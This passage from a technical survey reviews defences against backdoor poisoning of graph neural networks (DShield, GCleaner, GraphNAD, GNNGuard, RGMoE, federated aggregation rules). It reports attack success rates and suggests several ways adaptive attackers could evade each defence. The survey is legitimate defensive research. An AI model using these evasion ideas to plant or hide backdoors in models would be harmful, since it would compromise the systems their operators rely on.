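The theory formally covers SPEAR, which hides its trigger in the victim's own features, because the appendix defines a trigger as any set of changes to edges or features. However, the rest of the paper assumes that the attacker attaches trigger nodes, and Yang and colleagues did not test SPEAR.

The two scores would probably miss SPEAR. $S_{\text{ext}}$ measures how a node affects its neighbours, but SPEAR's trigger mainly affects the node that carries it. Some effect might still register, because the neighbours do receive the altered features. $S_{\text{int}}$ could even make the victims look safer than ordinary nodes. On OGB-arxiv, SPEAR's victims are extremely unlike their neighbours, and nothing in the neighbourhood indicates which features the attacker has rewritten, so the autoencoder would presumably reconstruct these nodes badly and give them low scores.

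PRAETORIAN could also measure how much a node's own prediction changes when the node is masked. But clean nodes rely on their own features too, so many of their predictions would change as much as a victim's. If the defender could find the victims another way, the unlearning step should still work, since CoGBD stops SPEAR with a similar step.

Feature triggers can also work without false labels. In *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*, Xia and colleagues (2025) report that such an attack had a 100% success rate on GraphSAGE, a widely used GNN, and reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.5%. It is one of the clean-label attacks that Yang and colleagues could not test because no public code was available.

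## Comparing the suspect model with a cleaner one

PRAETORIAN has little to detect when a clean-label trigger is in a node's own features, since the attacker adds no trigger nodes or false labels. A defender who has only the poisoned model also cannot easily tell whether it relies on a feature because the feature is informative or because an attacker planted it. A second model without the backdoor would allow a comparison, but the defender has to obtain one. DShield trains this second model on the same poisoned graph without using the labels. GraphNAD and an earlier method, GCleaner, fine-tune the suspect model on a small trusted sample and use the result to repair the original.

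### Two signs of poisoning

In dirty-label poisoning, the model learns from false labels to link the trigger with the target class. *DShield* (2025), by Yu, Ma and colleagues, therefore trains one GNN on the poisoned graph in the usual way and another without labels, then compares where the two place each node. On Cora, after attacks by GTA, UGBA or GB-FGSM (which uses a single optimised trigger node), the ordinary model placed the victim nodes close to genuine members of the target class, while the label-free model placed them far away. Yu and colleagues call this mismatch between a victim's label and its features and edges "semantic drift".

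Clean-label victims already belong to the target class, so they may show no drift. The two clean-label attacks in the paper, GCBA and PerCBA, change the victims' features but not their edges or labels. These attacks cause "attribute over-emphasis", which means the backdoored model relies heavily on the changed features. As a result, much the same features matter from one victim to the next. DShield measures this in the suspect model, without using the label-free one.

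### From two models to a list of suspects

DShield trains the label-free model by contrastive learning. It makes two altered copies of the graph, dropping some edges and blanking out some features in each. It then trains an encoder to give the same node similar representations in both copies, and different nodes dissimilar ones. It also trains a decoder to reconstruct each node's features from its representation, which helps to preserve what nodes of the same class have in common.

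DShield next compares every pair of nodes that share a label. If $z_i$ is node $i$'s representation in the label-free model and $h_i$ its representation in the suspect model, the semantic discrepancy is

$$D_s(i,j) = \max\big(0,\ \|z_i - z_j\|^2 - \|h_i - h_j\|^2\big)$$

Suppose the squared distance between a victim and a genuine member of the target class is 9 without labels and 1 with them, a discrepancy of 8. Two genuine members with squared distances of 2 and 1 have a discrepancy of only 1.

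A second matrix, $D_a$, covers over-emphasis. DShield uses the gradient of the loss to find the features that support each node's label, sets the others to zero, compresses the result to a few dimensions with an algorithm called UMAP, and again measures squared distances. It then combines the two matrices, giving more weight to the one whose entries vary more:

$$D = \frac{\sigma_s D_s + \sigma_a D_a}{\sigma_s + \sigma_a}$$

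where $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_a$ are the standard deviations of the entries.

For each label, DShield then uses the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN to look for one dense group containing more than half of the nodes with that label, and flags every node outside the group as suspect. This assumes that genuine nodes outnumber victims within the target label. Cora has about 270 labelled nodes in these experiments, or 39 per class on average, so the assumption holds for the usual ten victims and probably for the 30 in the paper's largest test. The 40 victims that Pan and colleagues used to test CoGBD would make up about half of the nodes with the target label.

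Since every class has some unusual members, DShield still has to work out which label is the target. It trains a temporary model and calculates, for each label $y$, the average squared distance $s_y$ between the suspects and the centre of the other nodes. A label counts as a target if its score is far from the median by the standard of the other labels:

$$\frac{|s_y - \mathrm{med}(s)|}{\mathrm{med}_c\,|s_c - \mathrm{med}(s)|} > \beta$$

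DShield clears the suspects with any other label, which limits the loss of genuine training data. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, which would select the ordinary labels. Its formula for important features also keeps those that raise the loss, and so count against the label, although the text describes the reverse.)

PubMed has only three classes, so at most one label can qualify under this rule for any $\beta$ of 1 or more. The median score has a ratio of 0, and whichever of the other two is closer to the median has a ratio of 1, because it sets the denominator. Yet Yu and colleagues report that DShield reduced the ASR of an attack with two target labels on PubMed from 89% to 0.15%, which this rule cannot explain.

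The final model minimises

$$L_{\text{clean}} - \gamma \log L_{\text{suspect}}$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the classification loss on the nodes that DShield keeps and $L_{\text{suspect}}$ the loss on the suspects with their current labels. As in PRAETORIAN's unlearning step, the second term trains the model against the target label. The logarithm makes this pressure fade as the suspects' loss grows, because the gradient of $\log L$ is the gradient of $L$ divided by $L$.

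### What DShield stopped

The following results all come from Yu and colleagues' own tests, with three runs each. The table shows ASRs on a GCN before and after the defence. EBA is a dirty-label attack that rewrites some of the victim's features.

| Attack | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 96.2% → 0.7% | 96.5% → 0.7% | 95.2% → 0.5% | 52.1% → 0.9% |
| UGBA | 97.5% → 1.3% | 93.3% → 2.2% | 94.8% → 3.5% | 99.4% → 0.0% |
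| GB-FGSM | 97.3% → 2.5% | 99.7% → 0.7% | 100.0% → 0.0% | 82.9% → 35.7% |
| EBA | 71.8% → 3.0% | 84.8% → 2.8% | 56.9% → 0.0% | 81.2% → 0.0% |
| GCBA | 81.7% → 1.1% | 78.9% → 1.9% | 60.5% → 1.7% | 26.8% → 0.0% |
| PerCBA | 84.9% → 3.4% | 100.0% → 8.1% | 7.1% → 0.0% | 18.1% → 0.0% |

PerCBA barely worked on Flickr and OGB-arxiv even without a defence, so DShield's two zeros there are weak evidence that it works. The results for a graph attention network are more convincing, because PerCBA's attack success rates on the same two graphs were 99% and 93%, and DShield reduced both to about zero.

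EBA's results suggest that DShield can cope with triggers hidden in features, which RIGBD cannot. They also suggest that Prune can help such attacks, since it raised EBA's ASR on Cora from 72% to 100%. But the feature triggers in these tests may have been unusually easy to spot. When Yu and colleagues varied trigger size on Cora, the attacker rewrote between 100 and 350 of about 1,400 features, whereas SPEAR changes about 29. A trigger that occupies fewer features may produce less over-emphasis to detect.

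DShield's clearest failure was against GB-FGSM on OGB-arxiv, where the attack success rate remained at 36% on the GCN and 32% on the attention network. Clean accuracy usually fell by less than three points, but under DPGBA on Cora it dropped from 84.6% to 78.3%. The defence took about a minute on Cora and 20 minutes on OGB-arxiv, or three minutes with a faster clustering implementation.

### Attackers who know about DShield

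Yu and colleagues also designed two adaptive attacks. AdaDA starts from UGBA and trains its own label-free model, then adds a penalty that pulls the victims' representations in that model towards the target class. AdaCA starts from GCBA and does the same with the compressed features from UMAP. The table includes the ASR on a model trained on a clean graph, with triggers added only at test time.

| Attack | Graph | Poisoned, no defence | Unpoisoned model | DShield |
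|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaDA | Cora | 84.5% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| AdaDA | PubMed | 88.7% | 40.2% | 32.6% |
| AdaDA | Flickr | 94.3% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| AdaDA | OGB-arxiv | 86.7% | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| AdaCA | Cora | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.7% |
| AdaCA | PubMed | 87.9% | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| AdaCA | Flickr | 68.3% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| AdaCA | OGB-arxiv | 19.6% | 4.6% | 5.2% |

AdaDA's triggers send 40% of PubMed's test nodes to the target label even when the model was trained on unpoisoned data, so a defence that only removed every poisoned node would leave an ASR of about 40%. The worst result, DShield's 32.6%, is slightly better than that. But DShield also reduced clean accuracy under AdaDA by seven points on Cora and six on PubMed.

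Yu and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker cannot optimise against the label-free model's actual parameters, because the defender trains that model only after the attacker has fixed the triggers. This makes the attack harder, but UGBA and DPGBA also train against a surrogate with different parameters, and their triggers transfer well. Each adaptive attack is also designed to evade only one of DShield's two matrices. An attacker could combine the two penalties, or attach trigger nodes to clean-label victims, whose labels would be genuine and whose own features would be unaltered. Any sign of the latter attack would have to come from the trigger's effect on the victims' representations.

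### How clean is a model trained without labels?

Training without labels removes one source of poison, but the model still sees every trigger node and rewritten feature, so it could learn to place nodes with triggers near the target class. GCBA was designed to attack contrastive learning this way. It rewrites the victims' features so that an encoder gives them representations like those of the target class, and a classifier built on the encoder then also has the backdoor.

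DShield seems to stop GCBA mainly by measuring how important each feature is to the suspect model. GCBA's attack success rate on Cora rose from 1.1% to 74.5% without UMAP, which makes this signal clearer, but was 0.3% without the reconstruction loss, which improves only the label-free model.

The label-free model is also not fully independent of the labels. When DShield makes the altered copies of the graph, it uses the suspect model to estimate which edges and features are important, and tries to preserve those. Edges between nodes with similar representations in the suspect model are more likely to survive, and the importance of a feature depends on the gradient of a loss that includes the poisoned labels. An attacker who influences the suspect model can therefore also influence the label-free model it is compared with.

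DShield depends heavily on this step. Yu and colleagues tested a version that drops edges and features at random instead. The poisoned labels influence this version less, but it fails to stop UGBA, whose ASR was 64% on Cora, 61% on PubMed and 96% on OGB-arxiv. Random dropping probably destroys too much useful information for the representations to separate victims from genuine members of the class.

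### Explanations as detectors

A defender with some trusted data does not need to find every poisoned training example. Work on this approach has mostly focused on graph classification. *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* (Jiang and Li, 2022) describes one of the first defences, which screens each graph when a user submits it to the model.

The method relies on an explainer, a tool that estimates how much each edge contributes to a prediction. Jiang and Li divide the edges into important and unimportant ones and calculate two quantities. "Fidelity" is the fall in the predicted label's probability when the important edges are removed, and "infidelity" is the fall when only they remain. The score is the difference between the two:

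$$\big(f(G) - f(G_{\text{rest}})\big) - \big(f(G) - f(G_{\text{imp}})\big) = f(G_{\text{imp}}) - f(G_{\text{rest}})$$

Here $f$ is the probability of the label that the model predicted for the full graph. The full-graph term cancels out, so the score is this label's probability on the important edges minus its probability on the other edges. If the model assigns the target label a probability of 0.95 on the trigger alone and 0.10 on the rest of the graph, the score is 0.85. A clean graph whose two parts give 0.80 and 0.60 scores 0.20.

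The method uses the coefficient of variation of the importance values, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, to decide how many edges count as important. A small trigger concentrates importance in a few edges, so the values vary a lot and the method removes few edges. A large trigger spreads importance more evenly, so the method removes more. In a graph with 80 trigger edges of importance 1 and 20 other edges of importance 0.1, the coefficient is 0.44. If this is the share of edges to keep, the method would remove 56 edges.

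The defender calculates the score for a small set of $n$ clean graphs and uses the highest value as the cutoff. If future clean graphs are like these, each has at most a $1/(n+1)$ chance of exceeding the cutoff. With 49 clean graphs, the false-alarm rate would be about 2%. When a graph exceeds the cutoff, the defence deletes its important edges and runs the model again. In one test on MUTAG, a set of molecule graphs, this lowered the attack success rate from 77% to 5%.

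Most of the triggers that escaped detection were in sparse graphs, where nearly every edge matters and a trigger stands out less. Jiang and Li did not test an adaptive attack. An attacker would only need to keep the trigger's score below that of the most extreme clean graph, so the trigger could still be important. A trigger that needed some support from the rest of the graph might achieve this.

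*XGBD* (Guan, Du and Liu, 2023) applies this idea to the training set. It extracts the subgraph that best explains each prediction, and treats a training graph as poisoned if the model still has a very low loss on that subgraph alone. This works less well for node classification, because GNNs also base many normal predictions on a small part of a node's neighbourhood. In Yu and colleagues' tests on Cora, two versions of XGBD left UGBA's ASR at 98% and 81%, compared with 98% without a defence.

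### Recovering a trigger and unlearning it

Detecting a poisoned input leaves the backdoor in the model. *No Matter What You Do* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduces GCleaner, which tries to remove the backdoor without access to the original training set. It first searches for a trigger that works on the suspect model, then trains the model to ignore that trigger.

The search relies on a side effect of backdoors. When Zhang and colleagues added triggers to different graphs, the outputs of the backdoored models became very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.91 instead of 0.42 to 0.50. For a clean model, adding triggers raised the similarity only from 0.37 to 0.42. GCleaner takes a set of clean graphs, uses an explainer to find the least important nodes in each, and replaces them with nodes from a trigger generator. It trains the generator to minimise

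$$\sum_{p,q} \max\Big(0,\ T - \cos\big(F(G_p'),\, F(G_q')\big)\Big)$$

where $F$ is the suspect model's output, $G_p'$ is clean graph $p$ with the generated trigger and $T$ is the desired similarity. (The published formula contains an extra minus sign, which would make the outputs less alike.) The search needs neither the target label nor the original trigger's size.

Replacing unimportant nodes makes the search harder, because the trigger has to override the parts of the graph that normally determine the prediction. On AIDS, a set of molecule graphs, triggers in random positions fooled the suspect model 82% to 100% of the time, about as often as triggers in unimportant positions. But after the model unlearned the randomly placed triggers, the original attacks still succeeded 15% to 31% of the time, compared with 2% to 7% after it unlearned those in unimportant positions. A pattern can therefore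 fool the model without being a good substitute for the attacker's trigger.

For the unlearning, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on the clean graphs and freezes it as a "teacher". The original suspect model is the "student". This is knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The student minimises

$$\|F_S(G') - F_S(G)\|^2 + \|F_S(G) - F_T(G)\|^2 + \lambda L_{\text{heat}}$$

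where $F_S$ and $F_T$ are the outputs of student and teacher, $G$ is a clean graph and $G'$ the same graph with the recovered trigger. The first term teaches the student to ignore the trigger, and the second keeps its predictions for clean graphs close to the teacher's. $L_{\text{heat}}$ compares heat maps of the nodes that matter in each layer with and without the trigger. The teacher sees only clean graphs, so it does little harm if its own backdoor survives fine-tuning.

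Using clean data equal to 3% of the dataset, GCleaner reduced the attack success rate of four attacks on four datasets to at most 6.9%, while clean accuracy fell by no more than 2.7 points. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the backdoor so that triggered graphs produce dissimilar outputs. On AIDS, this attacker could not keep both the attack success rate and clean accuracy high. The researchers see a basic conflict between making the outputs dissimilar and giving every triggered graph the target label. But a shared label only requires the target class to score highest, so the scores of the other classes can differ. AIDS has two classes, so the conflict may be milder in a task with many.

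### Fine-tuning, neuron pruning and GraphNAD

GraphNAD, introduced in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), followed about three months later from much the same group and does not search for a trigger. The paper starts from the simplest repair, which is to continue training the suspect model on clean data. Defenders can combine this with neuron pruning, which removes units of the network that may carry the backdoor.

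Neuron pruning has little in common with Prune, the defence that deletes edges. Prune sets entries of the adjacency matrix $A$ in the formula for a GCN layer to zero, which changes the data and can be done before training. Neuron pruning changes a trained model by setting whole columns of the weight matrix $\Theta$ to zero, and defenders usually need clean data to choose the neurons and repair the damage to accuracy. The GraphNAD paper compares its method with "Prune", meaning the defence that deletes edges.

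Fine-tuning alone removes the backdoor slowly, because clean data barely activate it and so training changes it little. These are the ASRs of GTA on PROTEINS, a set of protein graphs, after fine-tuning and after an earlier form of distillation. The average before either repair was 94%. GIN and GAT are alternatives to the GCN.

| Clean data | GCN, fine-tuned | GAT, fine-tuned | GIN, fine-tuned | GCN, distilled | GAT, distilled | GIN, distilled |
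|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84.4% | 86.0% | 42.5% | 72.5% | 79.5% | 41.1% |
| 10% | 79.7% | 63.3% | 35.8% | 69.6% | 52.0% | 30.9% |
| 15% | 72.1% | 58.4% | 27.3% | 47.7% | 31.6% | 23.4% |
| 20% | 63.4% | 38.9% | 22.9% | 59.2% | 23.5% | 21.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, fine-tuning needs 20% clean data to bring the attack success rate (ASR) below 25%, and distillation needs 15%. Both figures hold only for GIN. With 20% clean data, a GCN still has an ASR of about 60% after either method.

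GraphNAD also uses a fine-tuned copy as the teacher and the original suspect model as the student, but it compares their intermediate layers. In each layer $l$, it gives every node $v$ an attention value

$$a_v^l = \frac{d_v}{d_{\max}} \sum_c \big|F_{v,c}^l\big|^p$$

where $F_{v,c}^l$ is the node's activation in channel $c$, $d_v$ its number of neighbours and $d_{\max}$ the largest number of neighbours in the graph. With $p = 2$, the paper's preferred setting, a node whose activations are three times as large as another's receives nine times the attention, if both have equally many neighbours. This is meant to magnify the small differences between teacher and student. The degree factor also means that nodes with few edges count for less, so a sparsely connected trigger might attract little correction.

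GraphNAD also compares how the teacher's and student's representations change between layers. For each pair of layers, it calculates the normalised difference between their representations, which the paper calls a relation map, and measures how much the distributions of the teacher's and student's maps differ. Training minimises the student's ordinary classification loss, the differences in attention and the differences between relation maps, with equal weight on each.

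With 3% clean data, GraphNAD lowered the ASR of three attacks on four datasets to between 0.5% and 3.5%. Clean accuracy changed little in most cases, but fell by up to 5.7 points on COLLAB, a set of collaboration networks. The comparison terms in the loss matter. In one experiment, the classification loss alone left an ASR of 38.7%. Adding relation maps lowered it to 10.3%, adding attention instead lowered it to 3.6%, and adding both lowered it to 0.6%.

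It is less clear why the student should become cleaner than its teacher. The teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored model, and the table suggests that fine-tuning on 3% clean data leaves most of the backdoor intact. Both comparison losses are zero when the student equals the teacher, so a student that matched the teacher perfectly would keep whatever remains of the backdoor. GCleaner avoids this problem by using a recovered trigger to train the student, but GraphNAD's loss does not involve triggers. GraphNAD's success presumably depends on how training moves the weights away from their original values, which is harder to rely on than a loss that targets the backdoor directly.

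In the adaptive test, the attacker added GraphNAD's attention loss to GTA so that the backdoored model's attention would resemble that of a clean model. GraphNAD still reduced the ASR to between 0% and 7.9%. Accuracy fell by 10 points on PROTEINS and 12 on COLLAB, a loss that Zhang and colleagues describe as minimal. The attacker left out the relation maps, so the test covered only part of the defence.

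### Where the trusted data come from

The experiments with GCleaner and GraphNAD take the clean sample from the test set, which the attacker has not touched. A defender who instead drew 60 graphs (3% of the AIDS dataset) at random from a training set with 5% poisoned graphs would get three poisoned ones on average, and would have about a 5% chance ($0.95^{60}$) of getting none. The defender therefore has to get the sample from another source or inspect the graphs carefully, but checking labels by eye is unreliable for graphs and cannot reveal clean-label poisoning.

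Public datasets are another possible source. When GraphNAD repaired models for the AIDS dataset using two other sets of molecule graphs, the ASR was below 10% in five of six cases and 18% in the sixth. But clean accuracy was only 81% to 82% in three of the six cases. Since 80% of the graphs in AIDS belong to one class, a model that always predicted that class would do almost as well. GCleaner kept accuracy between 88% and 93% in a similar test, with ASRs of 9% to 13%.

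A trusted sample is even harder to define for node classification. With a typical two-layer GCN, the defender would have to be sure that a node, its label, its neighbours and their neighbours are all clean. GCleaner and GraphNAD were both developed for graph classification, and their papers leave node classification to future work.

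## Robust aggregation of neighbours and of federated updates

A defender without a trusted sample can still limit how much any single input counts, which researchers call robust aggregation. In a GNN, this means changing how a node combines its neighbours' messages. The term also refers to changing how a server combines the models it receives in federated learning, where several organisations train one model together.

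### Weighting neighbours by similarity or certainty

GNNGuard (2020) and RobustGCN (2019) are GNNs designed to resist attackers who alter edges or add nodes to make a model less accurate, which is a different threat from backdoors.

GNNGuard relies on homophily, as Prune does, but it reduces the weight of dissimilar neighbours and compares the nodes' current representations rather than their original features. In simplified form, neighbour $j$ of node $i$ receives the weight

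$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_{k\in N(i)} s_{ik}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two representations, or zero if the similarity is below a threshold. If three clean neighbours have a similarity of 0.3 and a trigger node has 0.1, the trigger node gets 10% of the weight instead of 25%.

RobustGCN represents each node by a Gaussian distribution instead of a fixed vector. It multiplies each neighbour's message by $\exp(-\gamma\sigma_j)$, where $\sigma_j$ is the neighbour's variance and $\gamma$ is a constant. With $\gamma = 1$, a neighbour with a variance of 0.1 keeps 90% of its weight and one with a variance of 2 keeps 14%. The defence relies on tampering showing up as high variance.

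Both methods help against the attacks they were meant for. Feng, Ma and Dai (2025), in *Backdoor or Manipulation?*, injected 40 malicious nodes into Cora to lower accuracy. An ordinary GCN fell from 85% to 70%, while GNNGuard reached 80% and RobustGCN 79%. Backdoors are another matter, as the ASRs that Pan and colleagues measured when they tested CoGBD show:

| Attack | Model | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
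|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | GNNGuard | 39.0% | 27.2% | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| GTA | RobustGCN | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 86.9% |
| UGBA | GNNGuard | 28.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 78.7% |
| UGBA | RobustGCN | 88.2% | 94.1% | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| DPGBA | GNNGuard | 89.4% | 96.1% | 92.9% | 96.8% |
| DPGBA | RobustGCN | 97.6% | 97.6% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| SPEAR | GNNGuard | 52.6% | 70.1% | 44.9% | 97.5% |
| SPEAR | RobustGCN | 90.8% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 96.0% |

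RobustGCN is hardly better than no defence, probably because it learns the variances it uses to weight neighbours from the poisoned labels. Every training node with a trigger attached has the target label, so the trigger is one of the most reliable signals in the training set, and giving trigger nodes a low variance reduces the loss.

GNNGuard failed against DPGBA, although Prune also uses cosine similarity and stopped much of the attack on every graph but Flickr. This may be because Prune deletes an edge before training, whereas GNNGuard may leave it with a small weight. Training on false labels can then make the model more sensitive to the trigger. In the example above, a response 2.5 times as strong would make up for the drop from 25% to 10%. GNNGuard may also do worse because it compares nodes' representations. After one layer, the victim's representation contains part of the trigger's,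 and vice versa, so the two look more alike than their original features did.

GNNGuard also lowered clean accuracy on Cora by four to six points. Its effectiveness against UGBA is uncertain. UGBA's similarity penalty should let it evade GNNGuard, and Feng and colleagues measured ASRs of 98% to 99% on all four graphs, but Pan and colleagues measured 0% to 28% on three of them. The two groups also disagree about DPGBA on Cora, where Feng and colleagues measured an ASR of 37% and Pan and colleagues measured 89%. Both found that DPGBA defeats GNNGuard on Flickr and OGB-arxiv.

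### Taking the median instead of the mean

A mean has no limit on what one extreme value can do to it. A median does, as long as the extreme values are in the minority. Suppose that a victim node and each of its clean neighbours contribute a value of 1, that each trigger node contributes −10, and that all the trigger nodes have an edge to the victim:

| Clean neighbours | Trigger nodes | Mean | Median |
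|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −2.7 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | −2.3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | −3.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| 1 | 3 | −5.6 | −10 |

The mean is negative in every row. The median discards the trigger nodes' values as long as there are fewer trigger nodes than there are nodes in the group made up of the victim and its clean neighbours. Once the trigger nodes outnumber that group, the median is worse than the mean, because it discards the clean values instead.

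Such victims are easy to find. The average node has four neighbours on Cora and 4.5 on PubMed, but a few well-connected nodes raise these averages, so many nodes have only one or two. An attacker with a new account and few contacts also controls such a node. UGBA tends to select training victims with few neighbours too, though for a different reason.

SoftMedian, from 2021, is a compromise between the two. It first takes the median $m$ of each coordinate over the neighbours' representations, then calculates a weighted mean in which each neighbour counts less the further it lies from $m$:

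$$h_i' = \frac{\sum_j w_j h_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_j - m\|_2}{T}\right)$$

With a large $T$, SoftMedian is close to the ordinary mean, while a small $T$ gives more weight to the neighbours closest to the median. Feng and colleagues tested SoftMedian against GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on four graphs. In 11 of the 12 cases, the ASR was between 14% and 53%, compared with 90% to 100% for a GCN. Some of the remaining ASR must be ordinary classification error, and victims with few neighbours may account for more of it.

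The twelfth case was DPGBA on Flickr, with an ASR of 99%. This may be due more to the model than to the attack, because SoftMedian's clean accuracy on Flickr was 40.32% under all three attacks, with no variation between runs. That suggests it put nearly every clean node into the same class.

### A mixture of experts

Feng and colleagues' own defence, RGMoE, keeps ordinary aggregation but uses many small GNNs, called experts, that attend to different neighbours. Another GNN, the router, selects a few experts for each node and weights their outputs. The idea came from an experiment with 48 experts on OGB-arxiv. When UGBA poisoned the graph, about a fifth of the experts still had an ASR below 20%, but the router sent fewer than 20% of the attacked nodes to experts that could resist it.

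RGMoE therefore changes both the experts and the router. For each expert, it estimates the mutual information between each neighbour's representation and the expert's output for the node, that is, how much one reveals about the other. The estimates form a vector $I_v^k$ for node $v$ and expert $k$, and training adds a penalty for every pair of selected experts:

$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(I_v^i, I_v^j) - m\big)$$

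where $m$ is the similarity that RGMoE tolerates. If a node has three neighbours and two experts have the vectors (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9), the cosine is about 0.01 and the pair incurs no penalty. Two experts that both rely on the first neighbour would incur one.

To retrain the router, RGMoE looks for nodes on which the experts disagree. For each node, it sums the KL divergences between each expert's prediction and the average prediction, and it flags nodes whose sum is more than one standard deviation above the mean. This resembles RIGBD's test, but with different experts in place of randomly thinned graphs. For flagged nodes, RGMoE trains the router towards the experts' average prediction instead of the given label.

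Averaging only helps if enough experts resist the attack. If 38 of 48 experts are certain of the target label, that label's average probability is still at least 79%. (RGMoE can also shrink the probability of the originally predicted class.) The need for enough resistant experts may be why neither diverse experts nor the new router was enough alone against GTA on Cora. The ASR was 80% with neither, 73% with diverse experts only, 75% with the new router only and 0.7% with both. Against DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, however, diverse experts alone reduced the ASR from 98% to 2%.

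With 48 experts, the full method kept the ASR of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA at or below 3.2% on all four graphs. With only 12, DPGBA's ASR was above 25% on Cora, PubMed and OGB-arxiv. Feng and colleagues write that diversity does not harm clean accuracy, but their ablation under GTA suggests that it does. The full method's clean accuracy was 42% on Flickr and 57.5% on OGB-arxiv, compared with 49% and 61% for the mixture without either change.

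The paper reports no adaptive attack. An attacker could train triggers against a surrogate mixture of experts and penalise disagreement between the experts, which would remove the signal the router relies on. Victim nodes with few clean neighbours would again be the easiest to attack, since the experts have little besides the trigger to attend to. SPEAR, which Feng and colleagues did not test, might avoid the defence altogether because it puts its trigger in the node's own features. The defence's penalty makes the experts rely on different neighbours, but all of them can still rely on those features.

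### Combining updates from many clients

In federated learning, each participant, or client, keeps its data and shares only the weights of its model. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *More is Better (Mostly)*, give the example of banks that want to detect fraud together, although each may see only its own customers' transactions. In every round, a server sends out the global model, each client trains it on its own graphs, and the server averages the results:

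$$w_{t+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_t^i$$

A malicious client can add triggers and false labels to its own graphs without anyone else seeing them. The server receives only weights, so it cannot use Prune, OD or other defences that inspect the training graph.

Robust update rules replace the average. With the trimmed mean, the server drops the highest and lowest values of each weight and averages the rest. Krum, as *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes it, selects the client whose weights are closest to those of the others in squared distance. In its standard form, Krum gives each client the score

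$$K(i) = \sum_{j\in C_i}\|w^i - w^j\|^2$$

where $C_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ clients closest to client $i$, and $f$ is the number of malicious clients that the server expects. The server adopts the model with the lowest score.

Suppose five clients report 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and 6.0 for a model with a single weight. The mean is 2.06. Trimming one value at each end gives a mean of 1.17, and Krum with $f = 1$ chooses 1.0. Both rules exclude the 6.0, but neither would detect a malicious client that reported 1.4.

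Such rules also need an honest majority. In tests on language models, *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) found that Krum kept the ASR near zero while clean clients dominated. Krum failed when many clients each held a few poisoned examples, because their updates then looked normal.

### Centralised and distributed triggers

Xu and colleagues compared two ways of planting a backdoor in a federated GNN for graph classification. In a centralised attack, one malicious client inserts the whole trigger into its graphs. In a distributed attack, several malicious clients each insert a different part, and the attacker can combine the parts at test time. The triggers were random subgraphs, as in SBA.

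The distributed attack did at least as well as the centralised attack in almost every case. For a graph attention network on NCI1, a set of chemical compounds, it led by 17.5 points with two malicious clients out of five and by 20.7 points with three. Both attacks were weak with 100 clients and a GraphSAGE model on TRIANGLES, a synthetic dataset. With 20 malicious clients, the distributed attack reached an ASR of 20.5% and the centralised attack 5.5%.

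The comparison between whole and divided triggers is confounded by the number of malicious clients. Each one poisoned the same share of its data, so the distributed attack, which used more of them, had more poisoned graphs and more weight in the average. A lone attacker contributes a fifth of the average with five clients and a hundredth with 100.

In Xu and colleagues' tests on graphs, a single part of a centralised trigger often worked about as well as the whole, whereas in earlier work on images a part did much less. In an image, the parts sit next to each other in a fixed position, and the model learns them as one pattern. A graph has no fixed positions, so the attacker inserted the parts at random nodes, and the model learned each part separately.

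The study also tested FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of clients whose updates resemble each other, on the assumption that malicious clients share a goal and honest ones differ. It stopped neither the distributed nor the centralised attack. The distributed attackers used different triggers, so their updates may not have resembled each other. The single centralised attacker's updates resembled no other client's, so FoolsGold gave it more weight and honest clients less. With GraphSAGE on TRIANGLES, this raised the centralised attack's ASR by about 20 points and lowered clean accuracy by more than 20 points. The published paper also claimed that FLAME, which clusters updates to filter out suspicious ones, had failed, but Xu and colleagues later withdrew the claim because they had implemented FLAME incorrectly.

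### When honest clients look abnormal

Krum would treat the 6.0 in the example the same way if it came from an honest client with unusual data. Clients' graphs can differ in size, density, features and class balance, and message passing carries all of these differences into the weights. Suppose one bank's fraudsters mostly deal with each other, while another's deal only with ordinary customers. The first bank's model learns to treat a fraudulent neighbour as a sign of fraud, and the second bank's model learns the opposite. If their updates to the same weight are +1 and −1, a malicious update of 0.5 lies between them, so a rule strict enough to exclude it would exclude an honest bank's update first.

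Differences between clients can also hinder the attacker. *FedLSG* (2026), which presents another defence for federated graphs, compared clients whose data all came from the same distribution with clients that each held a different part of a graph. Models from similar clients were consistently easier to backdoor, which the paper attributes to poisoned updates fitting other clients more easily when their data are alike. Diversity among clients may therefore weaken malicious updates, but it also makes them harder to recognise and often lowers clean accuracy.

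Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Backdoor Defense Against Federated Graph Learning*, propose FedTGE, which tries to separate clients by "energy" patterns rather than by the distance between their model weights. It trains local models to give a low energy score to benign samples and a high one to artificial malicious samples. It uses the resulting patterns to pick out benign clients, then makes similar clients' patterns more alike and adjusts how much those clients count in the average. According to the abstract, FedTGE needs no validation data and can handle very different clients, though a later test casts doubt on the second claim.

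### Repairing the global model

That test comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MULTIKD*. Their method, MultiKD, does not try to identify malicious clients. The server averages all the models as usual, then repairs the result by distillation, much as GraphNAD does. The averaged model is the student, and every client's model is a teacher, including the malicious ones. The server trains the student on a small set of clean labelled graphs by minimising

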